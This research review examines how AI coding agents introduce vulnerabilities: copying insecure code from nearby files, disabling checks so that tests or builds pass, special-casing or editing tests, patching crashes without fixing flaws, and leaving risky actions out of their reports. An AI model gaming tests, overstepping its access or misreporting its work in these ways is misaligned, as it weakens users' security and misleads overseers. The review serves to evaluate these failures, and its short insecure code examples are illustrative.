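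Agents could open the right code without recognising its importance. In their reports, they cited only 9% to 36% of the marked lines. They cited 62% of the functions or similar blocks that introduced the flaw, but only 24% of those elsewhere that the change depended on. An agent writing a feature needs this second kind of code to find out what requirements the new code must meet to work with the rest of the project.

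Yu and colleagues saw a similar gap between seeing a safeguard and using it. The shares of trajectories in this table are estimates from their figures:

| What happened | Share of trajectories | Secure pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a safeguard and used it | about 18% | 34.5% |
| Saw a safeguard but didn't use it | about 13% | 15.8% |
| Never saw a safeguard | about 69% | 12.7% |

An agent may see a safeguard and still not use it. Shen and colleagues describe a comparable failure in hunspell, a spelling checker. The developers' fix checks that a position lies inside a word before reading the character there. An agent running OpenAI o3 left out the check, although it could read the code that handles those positions. Missing checks of this kind were the most common flaw in that agent's working but vulnerable solutions.

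The first row does not show that finding safeguards caused the higher rate. Safeguards may be easiest to find in tasks that are also easy to secure. An agent already thinking about security may look for the check, but might have written secure code without it. The comparison between used and unused safeguards is even weaker evidence, because researchers judge use from the finished code, and code that contains the right check is naturally more likely to survive the attack.

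In 81% of the trajectories with a safeguard, the agent saw it before first editing the masked region. This rules out the possibility that agents usually came across safeguards while checking finished code. The odds of a secure solution were 2.4 times as high when the agent saw a safeguard at any point, and 2.1 times as high when it saw one before the first edit. The records don't show whether the safeguard was still in the model's context when it made its last edit. It may not have been in long sessions where the harness summarised older material.

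The single-call experiments strengthen the case that seeing a safeguard raises the secure pass rate. In trajectories where the agent saw a safeguard, whether or not it used it, the rate was about 27%, compared with 12.7% in the rest. In the experiments, which controlled what models saw, the experts' selection raised the rate from 12.6% to 24.8%. The gains are similar, although the experts' selection also included the data's path and the experiments used more models.

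On the 74 tasks where an insecure exemplar existed, 61.6% of the trajectories in which the agent saw it ended in working but vulnerable code, compared with 48.4% of those in which it didn't. This is also a correlation, but the experiment in which researchers inserted an exemplar found an effect in the same direction. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* tests the effect directly on agents.

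## How agents copy insecure patterns from existing code

The CASE-Bench researchers inserted insecure examples only into the prompts of single model calls. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, a 2026 study from ETH Zurich, tests agents that explore a repository on their own. It gives each agent the same task in repositories that differ only in how secure the related code is.

### One task, two versions of the surrounding code

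Suppose the photo site already has a contacts importer that also reads ZIP archives. There are two copies of the repository, and the contacts importer checks entry names in only one of them. An agent gets the same request for an album importer in both copies, and each album importer it writes is tested with the same attack. If the agent writes vulnerable album importers more often in the copy without the check, the missing check must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

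To count towards the secure pass rate, $P$, a solution has to work and withstand the attacks for every type of weakness that applies to the task. The gap between the two contexts is

$$\text{gap} = P_{\text{secure}} - P_{\text{insecure}}.$$

Some tasks also make sense in a repository with no related code at all. For these, the gap has two parts, the benefit of secure code and the harm of insecure code:

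$$\text{gap} = (P_{\text{secure}} - P_{\text{none}}) + (P_{\text{none}} - P_{\text{insecure}}).$$

### Web services next to insecure neighbours

In the first experiment, an agent writes a new web service in its own folder, next to as many as five finished services. The finished services use the same language and framework, but the new one doesn't depend on them and the agent doesn't need to open their files. The 96 tasks cover 24 services, each written in four frameworks. One service lets users save text templates and import a template from a file on the server.

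The researchers tested for seven types of weakness, including SQL injection, path traversal and badly protected passwords. They wrote a small patch to fix each weakness in each neighbour. A neighbour passes its functional tests with or without the patches, but it is secure only when all of them are applied.

The table gives the change in secure pass rate, in percentage points, compared with writing the service in a repository without neighbours. The entries for GPT-5.6 Sol with insecure neighbours and Claude Opus 5 with secure neighbours are calculated from the other reported figures.

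| Agent | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

These effects are small. Each agent produced 288 solutions per condition, so a drop of 2.1 points is about six solutions, and any single entry could be due to chance. But all three agents moved in the expected direction both times, which is more convincing. Both effects also grew for every agent when the researchers raised the number of neighbours from one to five. In these runs, they told the agents to follow the existing code style, an instruction that strengthens copying.

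More than half of the average gap comes from the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so an agent's copying from its surroundings is an advantage in a well-kept project.

### Neighbours with flaws that don't apply

The researchers also tested whether insecure neighbours lead the model to write careless code by making the whole project look careless. They chose neighbours whose types of weakness did not apply to the new service. If general carelessness were the cause, these neighbours should have done about as much harm as those whose weaknesses did apply. Instead, their effects were small and went in different directions for different agents, even when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style.

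This test was weaker than the main one because suitable neighbours were scarce. SQL injection applies to 19 of the 24 services. According to the study's own list of weaknesses, none of those 19 had more than four neighbours without an overlap, and eleven had only one or two. Fewer neighbours have a smaller effect anyway, so part of the difference may come from how few there were.

Another test avoids this problem. The researchers introduced one type of weakness at a time into neighbouring services where, as in the new service, that type could occur. New services then had more flaws of the same type, most clearly for badly protected passwords, path traversal and cross-site scripting (where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser). Flaws of a given type changed little when the neighbours had a different type of weakness. Agents seem to copy particular pieces of code rather than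 match the general level of care in the code around them.

### Real C and C++ projects

The second experiment uses real projects and past memory-safety flaws, with masked regions and neutral descriptions as in CASE-Bench. The researchers find code elsewhere in the project that does a similar job and edit it by hand to make a secure and an insecure version of the repository. In both versions, they check that the exploit works on the old vulnerable code and fails on the historical fix, so the edits do not change what counts as a safe answer.

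Five agents attempted each task five times. All five did worse in the insecure version, by 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points and by 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0% to 42.0%. The newest models in the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also did worse.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison has only 20 pairs, 16 of them from three projects (the video library FFmpeg, the document renderer Ghostscript and the smart-card library OpenSC), and five runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. The direction of the gap is much less uncertain, because the results for five agents point the same way.

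The security check in this experiment also requires code to build successfully rather than pass functional tests. A function that compiles but does nothing useful would count as secure, so 91.0% is not a secure pass rate in the sense used for SusVibes or CASE-Bench. This probably doesn't explain the gap, though, because useless code would count as secure in both versions.

### A missing bounds check in a smart-card driver

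One of the pairs comes from OpenSC, which supports many makes of smart card. The agent has to finish a function that chooses where to store a new file on a SetCOS card. The function appends a two-byte number for the new file to the parent folder's path, and tries the next number if that one is taken.

The driver for another make, MyEID, already contains this logic. In simplified form, the relevant part looks like this, with `+` marking the lines that exist only in the secure version of the repository:

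```diff
  path = parent_path;
+ if (path.length >= MAX_LENGTH - 2)
+     /* stop with an error */
  path.bytes[path.length++] = first_byte(number);
  path.bytes[path.length++] = second_byte(number);
```

The path is stored in a fixed-size array, and each of the last two lines appends a byte to the path. If the parent's path already fills the array, those bytes are written past its end, into adjacent memory.

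In the insecure version, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for similar functions, read the MyEID driver, identified the same pattern there, and wrote the same lines without a check, and the exploit crashed the program. In the secure version, the model found the same driver, wrote that it would copy the block "verbatim", and copied it with the check, and the exploit failed.

The agent did the same thing in both runs. None of its visible messages in the secure run mention the length of the path, and its reasoning is encrypted, so the safe answer is no better evidence than the unsafe one that the agent was paying attention to security.

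In the insecure run, the agent also looked in the Git history for an older copy of the file, but that copy had the same gap. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its runs. No agent succeeded, because the test environment had no network access. Models may still remember some of this code, and GLM 5.3 mentions doing so in 64.0% of its reasoning traces. However, memory is a poor explanation for the difference in results between the two versions of a repository, because an agent remembers the same things in both.

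### Why the gap is larger in real projects

The gap of 35.4 points is more than four times the 7.8 points for web services. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an agent filling in missing code in a real project has to read the surrounding code to make its own fit, whereas it can write a separate web service without reading neighbouring code. The smart-card task supports this explanation, because the MyEID driver is the obvious place to learn how OpenSC builds a path.

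The two experiments also differ in how closely the related code matches the flaw. In the C and C++ tasks, the researchers looked for code that resembles the missing region and added or removed the exact protection that the exploit tests for. In the web tasks, a neighbouring service may share only one of several weaknesses with the new service, and a solution has to pass every test. A solution that fails for an unrelated reason counts as a failure in both contexts, which shrinks the gap between them.

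How widely the larger figure applies depends on how the vulnerabilities were selected. Of 804 past vulnerabilities that were each fixed within a single function, an automatic search found sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project for only 253, or 31%. The search compares text, so it may have missed code that does the same job but is written differently. But for many vulnerabilities, the project may not contain any similar code to copy.

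Some unknown part of the 35.4-point difference in security is the benefit of a good example rather than the harm of insecure code. The two effects can't be separated because the C and C++ tasks depend on the rest of the project, so there is no version without related code to compare with.

### How the agents explained their choices

After some of the runs in insecure repositories, the researchers asked GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra why they had written the code that way. They asked only about solutions that the exploit had broken. In 76.5% of cases on average, the agent said it had followed another piece of code, and that code had a similar vulnerability. The rates for the three agents ranged from 75.0% to 78.8%.

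The agents' explanations are much weaker evidence of copying than the comparison between repositories, and are useful mainly because they agree with it. A model's later explanation may not describe what caused its choice. The researchers also asked only agents that had written vulnerable code in insecure repositories. If they had asked about the secure solutions too, the agents might have mentioned copying just as often, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the smart-card task. The samples are also small (the percentages for GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with 33 solutions each).

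When asked to review their vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, so ignorance of the flaw doesn't fully explain why they wrote it. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

### Does copying make a project decay?

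The researchers argue that each vulnerable contribution becomes a template for later ones, so a project's security may get steadily worse. They acknowledge that their experiments cover a single contribution. Extending the claim to a long series requires a separate argument, and in a simple model, copying alone doesn't lead to endless decline.

Let $v$ be the share of similar places in a project that lack the necessary check. Let $a$ be the rate at which an agent writes vulnerable code when all the existing places are secure, and $g$ the gap. If the agent models its code on one existing place chosen at random, the chance that the new code is vulnerable is

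$$a + gv.$$

As the agent adds more code, the share $v$ moves towards this value and settles where the two are equal:

$$v^* = \frac{a}{1-g}.$$

For GPT-5.6 Sol in the C and C++ projects, $a$ is at most 9% and $g$ is 49%, so $v^*$ is about 18%. If fewer than 18% of the places in a project lack the check, that share would rise. If half of them lack it, the share would fall, because only about a third of the new places would be vulnerable. The number of vulnerable places would keep growing in both projects because there is more code.

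These numbers are only an illustration. The 20 tasks aren't typical, and the model includes no repairs. An agent may also copy the most similar example rather than a random one, and then a single bad template in a prominent place could do far more damage. Still, whether a project becomes less secure depends on how secure it is at the start and how often people fix old flaws, and the ETH Zurich experiments don't measure either.

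### Applications built by pull request

DryRun Security, a company that sells security review for code, followed three agents through a series of changes. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game, one pull request at a time. The prompts contained no security guidance. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the 30 pull requests (87%) had at least one vulnerability by DryRun's count. The company also scanned each complete application before and after the work:

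| Application | Issues before | After: Claude Code | After: Gemini | After: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Allergy tracker | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

Issues accumulated in five of the six applications. Codex finished the sixth with one fewer issue than at the start. TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026), a copy of the company's press release, reports that Gemini also removed some of its early issues in later changes.

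DryRun's headline total of 143 issues is less useful because it may count the same issue twice, once in a pull request and again in a final scan. The total covers 38 scans, which matches one for each of 30 pull requests, two at the start and six at the end. The six final scans found only 53 issues altogether.

DryRun scanned the code with its own product, and the company has an interest in finding problems that call for continuous review. There was also no comparison group of human programmers. A game built from scratch will accumulate some flaws as it grows, whoever writes it. Without the number of flaws per change or per line of code, the table can't show that later changes were worse than earlier ones.

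The subject of a change seems to have mattered more than its place in the series. For all three agents, the third pull request for the game, which added logins and saved games, produced the most findings. Most of the serious problems in the finished games came from design choices in that change. Early flaws could also persist. In Claude Code's game, an operation that destroys data without requiring a login remained from the first pull request to the last.

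The agents also repeatedly failed to extend secure code already in the project to new code. All three wrote a working login check for ordinary web requests, but none applied it to the game's WebSocket connections, which stay open for live play. They also wrote code to limit the number of requests but never connected it.

### Independent studies of repeated edits

When Rawal and colleagues spread a self-contained task over three requests, the goal and the final tests stayed the same. For GPT-5 in Codex, the results depended on what the three requests asked for:

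| Requests | Secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| One request for the whole task | 50.1% | 15.1% |
| Three, adding features | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Three, changing earlier decisions | 35.6% | 14.4% |
| Three, reorganising the code | 43.9% | 14.8% |

The secure pass rate fell by as much as 21 points, almost entirely because solutions stopped working. The share of code that worked but was vulnerable hardly changed. Among solutions that still worked, the vulnerable share rose from 23% to 35% when features were added in steps, so there may also be a security effect. The fall in the secure pass rate greatly overstates any such effect, and the test covered only a short history of three requests.

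In an earlier experiment, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025), models rewrote each code sample ten times. The number of vulnerabilities per sample rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 6.2 in rounds eight to ten, according to the summary in *The Kitchen Loop* (2026). Even when the models were prompted to improve security, only 27% of the rounds brought a net improvement, mostly in the first three. This is direct evidence that vulnerabilities build up, but the models were older, and repeated rewriting differs from ordinary maintenance, where each change has its own purpose and most of the code stays the same.

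*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) matches real development more closely, although it doesn't measure security. In each of its 36 programming problems, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends its own code in stages. In one problem, it writes a search tool for Python files and later has to support other languages. Each stage starts a new session, so the agent has only the code to work from and has to build on its earlier decisions.

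Across 15 models, the code became more "eroded" in 77% of the runs, meaning that a growing share of its complexity sat in functions that already had many branches. Eroded code is harder to review, and it is easier to miss a check in it. Orlanski and colleagues compared the runs with the histories of 473 open-source Python projects, which deteriorated less often and by less. The agents also passed a smaller share of the error-handling tests as the problems went on (80.1% at the start and 62.2% at the end). Refusing bad input is often a security matter, so this result is the most relevant here. But later stages are also more demanding, and no agent in the benchmark continued from a clean copy of the code, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the agents' own earlier work.

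This design would test the decay argument if researchers added security tests and a clean copy of the program. After each stage, they would repair every flaw in one copy and leave the other alone, then give the agent the same next request in both. If the agent introduced more new flaws in the unrepaired copy, that would show that old weaknesses lead to new ones.

Finished applications can show how many vulnerabilities have accumulated during development. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 public web applications in which agents had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the code. They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application, and 91.0% of the applications had at least one. Four AI audits of each application identified possible vulnerabilities. Another agent then tried to confirm them with harmless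 attacks on the live site, and two of the researchers reviewed them afterward.

Deng and colleagues traced the flaws to commits by agents. One cause they identify is that agents lose track of security requirements during development, which would make long projects riskier even if agents never copied insecure code. However, the audit didn't compare the applications with human-written ones, and a total at the end doesn't show whether agents added the flaws steadily or mostly in the first version.

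## Edits that weaken security to make tests and builds pass

An agent can also make a project less secure by weakening its existing protections. Agents usually stop once the tests pass or the build succeeds, and removing a security check can be the quickest way to make that happen.

Suppose the photo site downloads pictures from a partner's server. The partner's test server uses a certificate that the site doesn't recognise, so the download test fails. The proper fix is to make the tests trust that certificate, which takes several steps. The shortcut is to turn off the certificate check:

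```diff
- picture = requests.get(url)
+ picture = requests.get(url, verify=False)
```

The test passes, but the live site no longer checks which server it has reached. An attacker who controls the network can pose as the partner and send any file.

Other protections can disappear in the same way, as in these invented examples:

| Protection | What goes wrong | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | The site can't write its log | `chmod 640 app.log` | `chmod 666 app.log` |
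| Access rule | A test user can't delete an album | `if album.owner != user: abort(403)` | `if user is None: abort(403)` |
| Strict parser | An old settings file won't load | `yaml.safe_load(text)` | `yaml.unsafe_load(text)` |
| Security scanner | A Bandit warning stops the build | `run(cmd, shell=True)` | `run(cmd, shell=True)  # nosec` |
| Security test | The importer accepts a malicious archive | `with raises(BadPath): import_album(evil)` | `import_album(evil)` |

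The wider permissions let any account on the machine rewrite the log, the relaxed access rule lets any logged-in user delete anyone's album, and the lenient parser lets a settings file run code. The `# nosec` comment makes Bandit skip the line, but the shell command is as dangerous as before. The altered security test passes only if the importer accepts the malicious archive.

Some of these edits can look like improvements. With Bandit's default settings, a `# nosec` comment hides the finding, so a before-and-after scan would count it as fixed.

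OpenHands' patch that bypassed Django's database layer removed a real protection, though a failing test may not have been the cause. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) describes a more general habit among agents of prioritizing code that runs over code that is correct, and of repeatedly hiding errors from the user. Researchers at Columbia University observed this while building more than 15 applications with five coding tools, but they don't report how often it happened.

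### Insecure commands in setup tasks

*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025) tested OpenHands with five models on 93 setup tasks, such as installing a project's dependencies or configuring a database. The agents had no security instructions beyond their default prompt. Of 455 trajectories, 94 (21%) contained at least one insecure action.

| Model | Actions | Insecure actions | Trajectories with an insecure action |
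|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,784 | 34 (1.9%) | 15 of 93 (16%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,342 | 21 (0.9%) | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,236 | 38 (3.1%) | 17 of 85 (20%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3,185 | 62 (1.9%) | 21 of 92 (23%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3,915 | 73 (1.9%) | 25 of 93 (27%) |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest share of insecure trajectories, partly because it took more than twice as many actions as GPT-4o. The two models' actions were insecure at the same rate.

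GPT-4o judged whether each action was insecure, given the task and the agent's stated reasoning. On 500 actions that experts had labelled, it flagged 11 of the 18 insecure ones and none of the safe ones. The reported precision of 100% is based on those 11 actions, and the researchers had tuned the judge's instructions on the same 500. Most of the insecure actions it missed were debatable and might be acceptable in a test environment.

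At most a third of the 228 insecure actions weakened an existing protection. About two thirds exposed sensitive information (CWE-200), typically by putting a password in a script or command. Another 45 involved overly broad permissions (CWE-284), such as `chmod 777`, which lets every account on the machine change a file. Most of the other 30 involved running downloaded scripts without verifying them (CWE-494) or disabling protections (CWE-693). In one case, the agent skipped the check that an SSH connection has reached the right machine.

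Ordinary errors can lead agents to weaken security protections. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple file and web tasks and simulated errors such as a missing page or a denied permission. In 64.9% of 2,000 runs with errors, the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk. Weakened protections are only part of that figure, which also includes actions such as sending unsolicited emails and searching unrelated files.

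Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 in four harnesses. In 624 runs with web errors, they found 95 cases of weakened transport security, the category that would include a skipped certificate check. In 144 runs with permission errors, they found 13 changes to access controls. In 406 successful runs without errors, they found only one medium-risk action of any kind. Across all models, the agents left 41% of their medium- and high-risk actions out of their final reports.

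Both studies count commands that agents ran, not code that they submitted. Skipping a certificate check for one download may change nothing in the project, while `verify=False` in a committed file affects everyone who uses the program.

Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, examined the files in 4,022 agent pull requests. They found at least one "security smell", a pattern that may indicate a weakness, in 38.9% of the pull requests. Most of these smells concern the integrity of outside software that the project relies on. The 38.9% figure doesn't show how often an agent removed an existing check. People working alongside the agents introduced 67.6% of the genuine leaked secrets.

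### Stopping a crash without fixing the flaw

An agent asked to repair a vulnerability can take a similar shortcut. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a vulnerable C or C++ project and an exploit that crashes it. A repair passes if the project compiles and that one exploit no longer triggers an error report. By this test, the best agent at the time repaired 34.0% of the vulnerabilities. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of *SEC-bench*'s 300 tasks. It also shows that a patch can pass without fixing the flaw.

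One example comes from mruby, an implementation of the programming language Ruby. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one case it didn't, and the code that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as a list and read outside the permitted memory. The developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, to stop the program if the value isn't a list. Other functions read their arguments the same way and can still crash. If the value happens to be a list, the program silently continues with the wrong arguments.

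Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch such repairs. In all 213 tasks, the proper fix is outside the functions named in the crash report. The researchers moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that a remembered fix wouldn't work. The repaired program has to block typically more than 30 variants of the exploit, pass the project's tests, and give the same output as a correctly repaired one on harmless inputs.

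Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original exploit in 97.2% of these tasks but met all the conditions in only 59.2%, a difference of 81 patches. In 33 of them, a variant of the exploit still worked. The other 48 stopped every exploit but failed a check on normal behaviour. Some of these also left the flaw in place, including all 18 that failed only the comparison of outputs.

These patches leave an old weakness in place rather than adding a new one, so they shouldn't count towards the rate at which agents introduce vulnerabilities. PatchBench checks for new memory errors on harmless inputs, and patches passed 95.7% of the time on average. The tasks aren't typical repairs, because the researchers chose flaws for which the crash report points to the wrong place.

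### Altered and special-cased tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat on tests by changing tests from two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. Agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by breaking a rule. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks when one expected value was changed in each, and 54% in a version where two tests contradicted each other. In that second version, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, including special-casing, which means recognising a test's input and returning the expected answer.

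Newer models differ widely. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the description. Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Edited the tests or fitted its code to the wrong test | Edited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 |
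| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 (69%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 (100%) | 0 |

Agents rarely edited the test file (27 of 840 attempts). Most of the agents that cheated changed their own code until the incorrect test passed. Kimi K3 usually explained the conflict to the user, while Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly.

Agents also tamper with tests when something else blocks their work. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took solvable repair tasks and added obstacles that an agent can't legitimately remove, such as locked source files. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried to gain administrator rights and later disabled the failing test. Across eight models, 3.89% of the runs with a lasting obstacle contained an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, reading protected credentials or skipping an existing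 test. All of these requests came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed outside help.

The tests in these experiments check whether code works, not whether it is secure. An agent that fits a program to a wrong test for FizzBuzz, a simple counting exercise, does no harm and might not weaken a permission check to pass a test. The closest cases involving security are the loosened checks and dismissed security tests in LSCBench's failure audit, which gives no counts.

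### Training, knowledge or instructions?

Developers train coding agents partly by rewarding patches that pass tests, and Chen and colleagues attribute agents' failure to stop to this training. Ozer and Nti's results partly fit this explanation. The models they tested had identical instructions, but their cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100% of attempts, so the instructions can't be the only cause. However, these models differ in many ways besides their training rewards. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often each copy removes a check.

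The setup tasks offer weaker evidence. GPT-4.1 completed the task in 55.3% of its secure trajectories and 31.2% of its insecure ones. Agents may take insecure shortcuts when they are stuck, or harder tasks may require more risky operations.

Missing knowledge could explain some insecure edits. In an example from *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025), a programmer asked for help with stray characters in a web address, and the code also contained `verify=False`, which turns off certificate checks. None of the tested models mentioned the danger. But the ETH Zurich experiments showed that a model may be able to recognise a danger and still not mention it.

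Kozak and colleagues also found that a security reminder often led to a safer action. After a reminder, GPT-4.1 replaced at least 95% of its insecure actions with ones that the judge accepted, so it could evidently produce safer ones. Claude 4 Sonnet did so only about half the time. The researchers don't report how the models did when they tried again without a reminder or feedback, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt alone.

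In PatchBench, the problem may be a poor understanding of the project. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%, so the limit explains few of the failures. The agents either couldn't find the cause of the crash or stopped looking once the crash was gone, and the success rates don't show which.

The best experimental evidence concerns unclear instructions. Ozer and Nti first told agents to follow the description but also that a task was accepted when all tests passed. After they added a sentence saying that the description takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, though it helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. In the experiment with obstacles,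 adding a tool for asking a person for help and instructions for using it cut the share of runs with unsafe requests from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents in that experiment could already end a task by reporting that they hadn't verified their work.

Training and instructions may both affect whether a model cheats. An instruction that stops one model from cheating may be unnecessary for another, as it was for the two Claude models.

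None of these studies measures how often agents remove a security check to make a test or build pass. To find out, researchers could give agents a feature request in a project where an existing safeguard makes one of the new tests fail. There would also have to be a safe way to pass the test that takes more work than removing the safeguard, such as installing the test server's certificate. In a second copy of the project, the same test would pass with the safeguard in place. If agents removed the safeguard more often in the first copy, the failing test would be the cause. Repeating the experiment with an instruction to keep existing safeguards would show how much of the problem clearer instructions can prevent.

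## Scans of agent commits and pull requests in public projects

Scans of public projects come closest to measuring the vulnerabilities that agents introduce in ordinary use. In these projects, people ask agents for changes they want, and somebody often reads the result before merging it, whereas in the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and tested whatever the agent returned. The scans cover only changes that researchers can link to an agent.

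Five studies supply most of the evidence. Liu and colleagues scanned commits with signs of an AI tool, and *SWE-chat* links commits to recorded agent sessions. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026), *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) and a study by Sakib and colleagues all use pull requests from AIDev.

| Study | Changes scanned | Method | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
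| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits | Semgrep, before and after | none | new security finding in 1.7% of commits |
| Hasan and colleagues | 4,762 pull requests without discussion | Semgrep, before and after | none | no net change in 98.53% |
| Sakib and colleagues | 4,022 pull requests that change high-risk files | two language models read the added lines | only for leaked secrets | "smell" in 38.9% |
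| Kraishan | 8,933 pull requests | text patterns in added lines | pull requests by people | 2.9% for agents, 4.6% for people |
| *SWE-chat* | commits from almost 18,000 sessions | Semgrep, before and after | commits that people wrote themselves | 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines for agents, 0.12 for people |

The two studies with a full human comparison point in opposite directions.

### Security findings in 302,579 commits

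Liu and colleagues counted 22,687 new security findings, 4.7% of everything their tools reported. The findings come from 5,142 commits (1.7%) in 1,643 of the 6,299 projects. A warning from Semgrep was enough to count as a finding. This partly limits the comparison with the SWE-bench scans by Sajadi and colleagues, which used stricter rules and had a highest rate several times lower than the 1.7% of commits here.

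Two Semgrep rules account for 59% of the security findings. The first (8,677 findings) warns when JavaScript code builds a file path from a variable. This would be a real vulnerability in the album importer, where the variable is a name from an uploaded archive, but the same line is harmless if the program chose the name itself. The second rule (4,792 findings) warns about text templates built from variables, where often the worst an attacker can do is forge a log entry.

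One of the more serious findings is in data-formulator, a Microsoft project. GitHub Copilot added a data refresh feature that pasted a user-supplied table name into a database query, so an attacker who controlled the name could have changed the query. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before a maintainer rewrote it.

The commits introduced about 1.5 security findings for each one they fixed. The matching rule is looser for fixes than for new findings, which may inflate the number of fixes and so lower the ratio. The researchers also left out commits that only delete code, which raises the ratio because some of those commits must have removed weaknesses. Most projects grow, and a growing project is likely to gain findings whoever writes the code, so without a human baseline the ratio can't show whether agents do worse than people.

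Commits by Claude introduced an average of 0.103 security findings each, compared with 0.045 for Copilot and 0.043 for Devin. These figures aren't adjusted for commit size. In AIDev, the median pull request changes 495 lines for Claude Code and 76 for Copilot. If their commits differ similarly in size, that alone could explain the gap in findings.

### Pull requests that nobody discussed

Hasan and colleagues studied 4,762 agent-written pull requests that maintainers of popular Python projects had merged or closed without any discussion. Codex wrote 4,557 of them, so this is in effect a study of Codex in the first half of 2025.

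They scanned the whole project before and after each pull request. The number of security findings stayed the same in 98.53% of cases and rose or fell in the other 70, so fewer than 1.5% of the pull requests made a project worse by this measure.

A net change of zero could hide a new weakness if the same patch removed an old one. Hasan and colleagues checked by hand cases where the rates of introduced and fixed weaknesses matched, and they attributed the match to coincidence, although the separate counts seem to suggest that patches often did both. For example, 9.80% of Cursor's merged pull requests introduced a CWE-770 weakness (a missing limit on resource use), and the same percentage fixed one.

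More likely, the comparison counted old findings that had moved as both fixed and new. The results for general code quality show the same pattern more strongly. 93.30% of Codex's merged pull requests were counted as introducing duplicated code, and 93.14% as removing some. Pylint, the tool behind these figures, includes line numbers in its message about duplicated code, so inserting a line higher up can make an old message look new. The net figure avoids this problem and is more reliable.

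Many of these changes also gave the agent little chance to introduce a vulnerability. About 60% left the project's total complexity unchanged, which suggests they added no functions or branches.

The rate is much higher for pull requests that deal with security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 of them with Semgrep. Among Copilot's pull requests, 11.8% of the merged ones and 14.6% of the rejected ones had at least one new finding. The total of 853 findings is less informative because about a third of them (289) are slow regular expressions in rejected Copilot pull requests, only about 15 of which had any findings.

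### Smells in build and container files

Sakib and colleagues report 38.9%, by far the highest rate in the table. They included only pull requests that changed high-risk files, such as build automation, container and server configuration, shell scripts, and files that hold passwords. Two language models read the added lines, and a warning from either counted. On 376 changes that people had labelled, the models found 77.5% of the smells, and 90.8% of their warnings were correct, according to the team's poster about the study.

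Of the 8,701 smells (patterns that may indicate a weakness), 82.3% concern outside software, mostly unpinned installations or changeable version tags. Here is an invented example from a build file:

```diff
- uses: actions/checkout@v4
+ uses: actions/checkout@v5
```

This line makes GitHub download and run somebody else's script each time it builds the project. The script's owner can point the label `v5` at different code. If attackers took over the owner's account, they could point it at malicious code, which every project with this line would then run. Naming the exact version of the script by its commit identifier prevents that.

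The line is a code smell because it makes a possible future attack worse. It isn't a vulnerability in the project, since an attacker can't exploit it until someone else's account is compromised. Many careful programmers write it this way.

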